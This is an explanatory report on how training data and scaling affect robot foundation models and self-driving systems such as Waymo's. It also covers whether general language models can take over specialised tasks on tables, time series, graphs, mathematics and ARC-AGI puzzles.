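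Vigl advises using an inductive bias if it works well at scale and avoiding one that makes scaling harder. Results on small datasets are a poor guide to whether a symmetry will work well at scale. According to Vigl and colleagues, Batson and Kahn found in 2023 that different jet classifiers had different scaling exponents, and that their ranking could change as the dataset grew.

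## Robots and driving: whether the missing data can be collected

Particle physicists can get more training data by running their simulator for longer, but roboticists cannot rely on this because simulators still reproduce touch poorly. They also cannot download what they need from the web, as language-model developers did. A sentence on a web page is a complete training example for a language model, but a training example for a robot has to pair what the robot sensed with the movement it made next. A cooking video that shows a hand slicing an onion does not record how hard the cook pressed, or the commands that would make a two-fingered gripper do the same job.

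### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

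Text alone accounts for most of the first figure. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, or about 333 tokens, would need 42 billion minutes to read them all, or 80,000 years without sleep.

The weaker part of the estimate is the assumption that collection stays at one year of data per year. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours, or 31 years, of data and was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At that pace, one company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If its total instead doubled every year from the half a million hours it had in April 2026, it would get there in about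 11 years. However, Generalist's recordings come from devices that people wear or hold, so they show human movements but contain no robot commands.

Goldberg's comparison also relies on guesses that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model and that an hour of movement is as useful as an hour of reading. Hours are a crude measure because they don't reflect how varied the data is. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of robot data in four years, but its machines were sorting packages, and that data will not teach a robot to cook.

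### From a vision-language model to motor commands

A robot may need less data of its own if it can borrow knowledge from the web. This is the idea behind the vision-language-action (VLA) model, now one of the two most popular designs for robot foundation models. (The other predicts future video or states and uses the prediction to choose actions, as V-JEPA 2-AC does.)

Developers start with a vision-language model that has learned from web images and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. They add a smaller network, often called an action expert, that produces movements. Then they train the combination on recordings of robots at work. The input is the camera images, an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and often the current position of the robot's joints. The target is the movement the robot made next, usually under a person's control. Learning to copy demonstrations is called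 imitation learning.

π0.7, a robot model that the American start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has a vision-language part and an action expert. The first is Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, and the second has 860 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes the VLA design to 552 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as π0.7 has.

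Early VLA models turned each movement into tokens and predicted them one by one, as language models do with text. Rounding a smooth movement to a limited set of tokens loses precision. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to learn a better set of tokens. The other is flow matching, in which the action expert refines random numbers into a short stretch of movement, much as SimpleFold does with atom positions.

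The robot carries out some of that movement, takes new images and predicts again. It has to do this quickly because, as the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* points out, while a chatbot can pause before the next word, an arm has to keep moving as objects slip and new images arrive.

A robot can learn from web pretraining what a stapler is, but not how much force it takes to close one. It still has to learn that from physical data, so the question is how quickly such data improve its performance.

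### What the scaling experiments measured

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, is the most careful public experiment. The team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the work concerned two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They varied how many places they collected demonstrations in, how many different bottles or mice they used, and how many demonstrations they collected for each. They tested every model in places or on objects absent from its training data, and a person scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

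The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. With 32 places, each with its own object, the robot scored 0.933 on the mouse task. The fitted line predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 such pairs, or 37 times as many to cut the shortfall by a factor of about seven. This implies an exponent of about 0.5, which is steep compared with text, though each line is fitted to only six points.

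Performance levelled off after about 50 demonstrations for each pair of place and object. The team then tried this method on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in unseen places with unseen objects.

Model size mattered only in the visual encoder, the part that processes images. Enlarging it raised the score on pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90, while the largest version of the network that produces movements did slightly worse than the smaller ones. The encoder was a version of DINOv2, pretrained on ordinary images. An encoder of the same size without pretraining scored 0.03, so success on the task depended on data from outside robotics.

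These results are encouraging but narrow. Each model learned one task, and the researchers did not test whether a robot could learn new tasks from data on old ones. They estimate that this would take demonstrations of thousands of tasks.

Companies have since run larger experiments on many tasks at once. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased the pretraining data for two-armed robots from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and success rates rose throughout, with no sign of levelling off. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of its data, trained them further on particular tasks, and fitted this formula to the error in predicting the next action:

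L = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data.

The formula sets no lower limit on prediction error, so it cannot hold indefinitely. The Tsinghua team also found that prediction error often failed to track how well a robot performed. A robot can make many tiny errors and still pick up a cup, but a single error at the wrong moment can make it drop the cup. Generalist partly addressed this concern by running blind comparisons on real robots, in which models with more pretraining succeeded more often.

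### Company results from 2026

The strongest results of 2026 come from companies testing their own models. In April, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported success rates on three tasks, each learned with about one hour of robot data. The pretraining data consisted only of recordings of people wearing the company's devices.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
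| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns use the same model design, so they are good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because the company not only enlarged the dataset but also added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. The company says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

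In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested whether a robot could learn a task from a single demonstration, placed in the model's input like an example in a chatbot's prompt. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small updates to the model's parameters, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the success rate to 83%. These rates are too low for most jobs, but they suggest that broad pretraining can greatly reduce the data needed for each new task.

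Physical Intelligence reports similar progress. *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that combines skills it learned separately. According to the company's statement in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*, the model folded T-shirts with a type of arm for which it had no laundry data. Its training data did include other robots folding laundry, so it was applying a known skill to a new robot body. In October the company began offering its models to outside developers, which should produce more independent tests.

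### What each source of data lacks

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet video | About 35,000 years on YouTube alone | Motor commands, forces and precise 3D motion |
| Wearable devices and hand-held grippers | Real contact, recorded cheaply in many places | The robot's own body and motors |
| Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely | Exact commands for that robot | Speed, low cost and often any sense of touch for the operator |
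| Simulation | Unlimited attempts with complete records | Accurate friction and deformation |
| Robots at work | Real tasks and real mistakes | Variety, because robots get only the jobs they can already do |

Simulation works well for drones and walking robots. Goldberg explains that handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on tiny details of the surfaces in contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

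Generalist found a use for simulation that avoids some of this problem. Its GEN-1.5 model was pretrained without simulated data, yet for some tasks it could follow a demonstration recorded in a simulator. The demonstration only had to show what to do, since the model had already learned about contact from real recordings.

Video of people may become more useful in a similar way. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models became able to learn from human video as they grew. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* describes robots learning to handle new objects from first-person video and a few robot demonstrations. Without either, the model picked up and placed ten unfamiliar objects only 15% of the time.

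Physical Intelligence found that simply pooling data from robots, people and earlier versions of its models gave poor results. It addressed this by adding more context to the prompt that accompanies each example.

### Engineering first, or data first

Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect the language-model approach to produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that learned systems will eventually win, but thinks getting enough data could take too long. He wants companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering.

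A learned model might choose where to grasp a package, for example, while a conventional program calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there. That calculation is ordinary geometry, so the robot doesn't need to learn it from examples. Engineers can also test and replace each part separately. A system built this way can start useful work sooner, and the data it records while working improves the robot and prepares it for related tasks. Goldberg's main examples are Ambi's package sorters, which still drop a package a few times an hour, and Waymo's driverless taxis. He has a financial interest in Ambi, and his account of Waymo's methods is second-hand.

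Other roboticists defend engineering in its own right. At a May 2025 debate described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Leslie Kaelbling argued that systems without explicit models may work until they suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Frank Park added that physics supplies principles of motion and force that data alone cannot fully capture.

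On the other side, Daniela Rus replied that nobody can write equations for folding laundry or for working safely beside a person. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously programmed by hand.

In the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour planning and separate modules predicts that data will "eventually" solve robotics, and gives much of the credit to cheap equipment. A complete mobile robot kit with four arms now costs about as much as a single research arm once did, and hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. The roboticist still expects future systems to have separate parts, but expects those parts to be trained together and divided according to what data exist for each. The roboticist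 also expects human demonstrations to run out, after which robots will have to learn from their own attempts.

Goldberg and this reply therefore agree on the goal but differ on how to reach it. Generalist's results weaken Goldberg's case somewhat, because they came from a large dataset that did not require a fleet of working robots. But folding boxes 200 times in a row is still far from the reliability needed where a failure could kill someone, and driving is the best test of that reliability.

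### Why driving data are easier to collect

Driving avoids most of the difficulties in the table above. A car can record a human driver's steering and braking, which are the same controls the machine will use. Because the aim is to avoid contact, a simulator does not need to reproduce the friction of a fingertip. Driving data can also be collected on trips people already make, whereas people fold towels by remote control only to train robots.

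The other vehicles on the road supply data too. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's car. Ten miles of watching other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. The team warns that all the recordings came from sensors on Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

Their main study used 447,000 hours (51 years) of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 transformers with up to 118 million parameters to predict where up to eight road users would go over the next 11 seconds. The loss followed a power law in compute, with signs of a floor. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best model for driving was about 50 times smaller than the best language model.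 The team suggests that driving requires less stored knowledge than language, and that because most driving is uneventful, a model needs a lot of data to see uncommon situations.

Models with lower loss also drove better in simulation. The team adapted the models to steer a car through 30-second scenes in which some of the other road users could react. A run failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as pretraining compute increased. This is better evidence than prediction error alone, though not every failure by this definition is necessarily dangerous.

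These models worked from a list of vehicles, lane lines and traffic lights that another system had already extracted from the scene, rather than from camera images. The results therefore support scaling one learned part of a larger system. Baniodeh and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of a system that handled everything from perception to planning and was trained on 30,000 hours of driving. That study also found a power law in the amount of data.

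### What Waymo engineers and what it learns

Waymo once used many small models, such as ones for detecting pedestrians or traffic lights, but has replaced them with a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current design. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. Waymo can train all three networks together. It then uses large versions to train smaller ones that run fast enough in the car.

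Engineers still choose the three kinds of sensor and give the car a detailed map. They also require the networks to produce explicit lists of objects and road features along with their internal numbers, so that other programs can check them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate safety system, itself partly learned, checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it.

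A strictly end-to-end system goes directly from raw sensor data to steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such systems, and Tesla also relies on cameras alone. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo's post gives no figures for that comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start.

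The difference is also smaller than it sounds, because Waymo trains its networks end to end and says it prefers data to "brittle human priors". According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo does not let a vision-language model drive on its own because such models can respond slowly and unpredictably, misjudge where objects are, and sometimes report objects that do not exist. Waymo is therefore a good example of Goldberg's combination, though learning has steadily taken over work that engineers used to do.

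### Waymo's record through November 2026

A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo itself reported a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. These results are strong evidence that a system combining learning and engineering can drive safely on city streets, but they don't show that a pure end-to-end system with the same data and sensors would do worse.

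Waymo's record on freeways is shorter and worse. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Freeway rides resumed in July. On November 5, three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then suspended freeway rides in every city. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

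Waymo's cars repeated a known mistake after a recall, even though the company's 2025 training data already included construction zones and road closures, and it can simulate rare events and review millions of miles of driving a week. Neither its maps nor its separate safety check prevented the error. Even the largest driverless fleet can have too few examples of an uncommon situation, or its software can fail to learn enough from the ones it has.

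## Whether general language models can take over specialised tasks

Each system in the last several sections serves one field. If a strong enough language model could do the same work, these fields would not need separate routes to AI capability.

A language model can take on a specialised task by replacing either the specialised method or the person who would have run it. Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will repay their loans. The language model replaces the method if an employee pastes the records of past loans into a prompt and asks for predictions. It replaces the person if it writes a program that fits boosted trees to those records, or if it passes them to a specialised model such as TabPFN and reports the result.

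Progress in language models carries over directly to a specialised field if the models compute the answers themselves. If they instead write programs or call other models, accuracy still depends on those programs and models, which somebody has to keep improving.

### A review of 186 papers

Rezaee reviewed 186 papers from 2016 to 2026 on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, images and proteins. Rezaee found that language models had succeeded in narrow cases but had not generally replaced specialised models.

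Rezaee separates four abilities that people often treat as one. In a network of friendships where each person has a number, changing the numbers does not change who is friends with whom. A model can describe this structure if it can explain that fact in words. A text version of the network preserves the structure if it contains enough information to work out the friendships. The model computes with the structure correctly if it gives the same answer after the renumbering, and it learns the structure efficiently if it learns to do this from a realistic amount of data. In Rezaee's assessment, language models can describe the structure of all nine kinds of data, but the evidence for the other three abilities is patchy and often negative.

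The successes mostly come from tasks with very few labelled examples or from data that already consist of symbols. The review's best result for text-like data comes from MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters. It beat graph networks at predicting several molecular properties. But MoLFormer was trained only on molecules, so it is a success for a general architecture rather than for a general language model.

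One person chose the review's papers, and a check against a second rater found only moderate agreement (0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Many of the main experiments used models as old as GPT-2, PaLM and GPT-4. Rezaee's standard for replacing structure is also strict, because a model must respect the relevant symmetry as well as predict accurately. The unconstrained transformers used in atomic simulation respect rotational symmetry only approximately and still work well, so a user could reasonably accept a language model that fails this test but makes better predictions. Direct comparisons with current models are therefore more informative than the review.

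### Tables

Language models can appear to predict values in a table when they are partly remembering them. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of two common tutorial datasets, Iris and Wine. Slightly altering the digits and rewording the columns cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised datasets, but had no effect on their accuracy on new ones. Memorisation was clearer when GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ index. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which the data did not cover. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022.

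Both models still did reasonably well on new tables. When Bordt and colleagues removed the column names and rescaled the numbers, the models beat random guessing but did worse as the number of columns grew. Much of their success on new tables therefore depended on information about what the columns meant.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found the same weakness in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the labelled and unlabelled rows in a single prompt, without tools. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. The model could find and copy the right answer when they hid it in one of 60 columns, so it had no trouble reading the table.

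Claude had difficulty combining columns. The researchers replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, producing versions with one, two, four or more columns. As the number of columns grew, eight classical methods stayed level or improved, while Claude got worse. From about 16 columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common label. Garnelo's company makes a rival model for tables. The test also excludes the background knowledge that helps language models most, because random mixtures have no meaningful names.

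That knowledge is most useful when labels are scarce. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared language models that received no labelled rows with TabPFN-3 Plus, which received 16. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 established datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.731 and TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.736. On eight datasets released after the language models' training data ended, they scored 0.664 and 0.693. The wider gap on new data suggests that memory of the older datasets helped GPT-4o-mini here too, though it is a small, old model.

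The newest test used a company's private transaction records, which no public model should have memorised. *VRLLM* (2026) reports that, without any training examples, GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models. But every leading model scored zero on the measure that mattered for production, the share of target cases caught under a strict limit on false alarms. Their scores were also coarse. When asked to rate 10,000 transactions from 1 to 1,000, GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different values and Claude Fable 5.1 used 114. The study concludes that a model still needs training on the company's own labelled data.

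Giving a large table directly to a language model is too expensive. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than fits in Claude's context window. At the price of Opus 4.6, each attempt would cost about $80.

### Time series

Rezaee's best evidence on forecasting comes from *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, in which Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three well-known forecasters. Each forecaster turns a time series into the internal format of GPT-2 or LLaMA, runs it through that model and converts the output into a forecast. In some versions the team replaced the language model with a single simple layer, and in every version they retrained the rest of the forecaster.

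Three forecasters were each compared with a version that had no language model, using 13 datasets and two measures of error. Of the 26 comparisons for each forecaster, the version without the language model won 26, 22 and 19. Starting from random parameters instead of pretrained ones did not hurt performance, and neither did shuffling the order of the input. The forecasters evidently made little use of what the language models had learned about sequences. However, none of them used a language model to read the numbers and reason about them, and the base models are now very old. The result is evidence against one design, and a modern model used differently could do better.

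A general language model did take over a specialised forecasting task in *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which is the strongest evidence for language models on time-series data. The benchmark uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each test, the model sees how a quantity responded when certain conditions changed in the past, then forecasts it under another change. The score is the reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

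| Model | Type | Score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 72.5% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 70.0% | 355 |
| t0-gamma | Pretrained forecaster | 64.5% | 0.04 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained on tables | 50.8% | 21 |
| XGBoost, untuned | Boosted trees | 42.9% | 0.07 |

The language models received the numbers as text and made the forecasts themselves. Claude took about 6,000 times as long as t0-gamma, which would matter to a retailer forecasting a million products but not to an engineer planning one power grid.

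Its lead also depended on how many conditions changed at once. When the new values lay outside the range seen before, Claude and Gemini both scored 75% with one changing condition. With five, their scores fell to 19% and 15%, while t0-gamma scored 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 had similar trouble combining columns, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

The benchmark may suit language models because Ashok and colleagues gave each condition an exact, consistent effect, which a model can infer from a few past events. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) tested a broader set of forecasting tasks and found that models pretrained on numerical series took the top six places, and that language models still had difficulty generating numerical forecasts directly.

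### Graphs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, such as people joined by friendships. Somebody has to choose how to describe a graph in text before giving it to a language model. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) varied only this wording. With one style of prompt, Google's PaLM model scored 75.2% on the simple task of counting a node's links when the text listed each node's neighbours together, and 13.4% when the text described the graph as a social network.

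An ordinary program could recover the same graph from either description, so the text had preserved the structure, although Rezaee treats this as a failure to preserve it. The model had failed to compute with the information. A better model can fix that kind of failure, and later models largely have. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 24 graph problems written in four formats. The gap between the best and worst format was 9.2 points for QwQ-32B but only 2.8 for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and the study included no newer models.

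Large graphs remained hard for longer. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that most models got fewer than half the answers right once a graph had more than 120 nodes. The models made mistakes in individual steps, lost track of the graph and used much of their reasoning on checks that rarely helped. Most of them were open models from 2025, so the best current models may do better.

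Writing a program avoids these problems. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, had a language model design an algorithm and turn it into code, which then ran on the graph. On the benchmark from Fatemi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.3% when it worked out the answers in words and 99.9% when it wrote the code. (The method allows a stronger model to design the algorithm, so GPT-4o-mini may not deserve all the credit.)

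These graph problems have exact algorithms, so they never needed a specialised neural network. Predicting whether a molecule is toxic is also a graph problem, but nobody knows a short program that solves it, so the code would have to train or call a specialised model.

### Tools and attached modules

Rezaee finds that the strongest recent progress has come from this kind of tool use. One system, MLE-STAR, searches for existing machine-learning methods, combines them and refines the result. It earned medals in 64% of the data-science competitions its developers tested it on. With another system, a company prepared data for prediction in one day instead of three weeks. The language model contributes skill in both cases, but other methods still make the predictions.

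Forecasting can be split between a language model and another model. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), the other model produces the baseline forecast, and the language model revises it using information missing from the numerical data. For example, it could raise next week's forecast because a sale is planned. Each revision is an explicit step that a person can check.

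Developers can also attach a specialised part to a language model. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) adds a graph encoder, and the combined system can reason about graphs of up to 2,000 nodes. Rezaee describes this as moving the specialisation to another part of the system. The action expert in a vision-language-action model for robots is a similar case.

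Training on specialised data can also improve a general model's performance on other tasks. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins. The model still needed a separate module to convert its internal states into coordinates. With that module, it scored 2.7 to 3.5 times as high on structure prediction as the original model did when writing coordinates as text. The team then removed the protein modules and tested the language model on ten other benchmarks. Its average accuracy had risen from 45.1% to 48.3%, and its score on hard graph questions from 32.7% to 39.5%. Training on false or scrambled structures raised the average by less than one point.

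### Mathematics

Mathematics, which is not among the nine kinds of data in Rezaee's review, is the strongest case for general language models replacing specialised systems. In 2024 the leading systems were specialised. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a small language model trained on 100 million artificial examples suggested extra points and lines to draw, and another program worked out the consequences of geometric facts. AlphaProof learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

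A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model not built for the olympiad. Google used a version of Gemini, also a general model, but gave it extra training in mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

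Results went far beyond contest problems in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking the proof by computer.

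The single prompts are good evidence of generality, because they mean nobody built a separate system for each branch of mathematics. Jakub Pachocki also places OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs in the same line of progress as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests a general language model but does not rule out a lot of extra training on mathematics. A proof checker is a tool, but it only confirms a proof the model has already found. These results therefore belong to the first of the three ways, in which the language model does the specialised work itself.

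Mathematics has two advantages for general language models that cell biology lacks. Its problems and solutions already consist of words and symbols, so writing them as text loses nothing. A computer can also check formal proofs quickly, so a model can learn from its successful attempts.

These two features are not enough, because the graph problems have both and models still failed on large ones. One likely reason is that a proof can be short once someone has the right idea, while a question about a graph with hundreds of links may need hundreds of correct steps. The graph tests also used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

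### ARC-AGI puzzles

On the ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, small specialised networks have at times done better than large general models and at other times worse. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). This gives a small network many steps of computation. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a related network with 27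 million parameters had already scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. That approach needed only about 1,000 training examples.

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Another small system, CompressARC, had no pretraining and learned from each puzzle separately. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI contest, lists CompressARC's scores as about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

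General models then overtook the small networks. By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was "almost saturated", according to ddxgz's personal blog post *gap between human frontier models*. The small networks had shown that these puzzles do not require billions of parameters, but a score of 8% was no longer competitive.

Small systems still have a role because they cost less to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a competition track with a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The track attracts efficient, purpose-built systems, while the main leaderboard includes any system that costs less than $10,000 to run.

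ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with short games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18% on games that were not fully public. Both models were several versions old by December.

In July a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games for a total of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Developers can study those games in advance, so the score is not comparable with the earlier ones. Tycho uses a general model, which had no specialised network to call. Part of its solution was to have a small world model written for each game. This is a program that simulates the game, which the general model can test against what has happened so far and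 use to plan moves.
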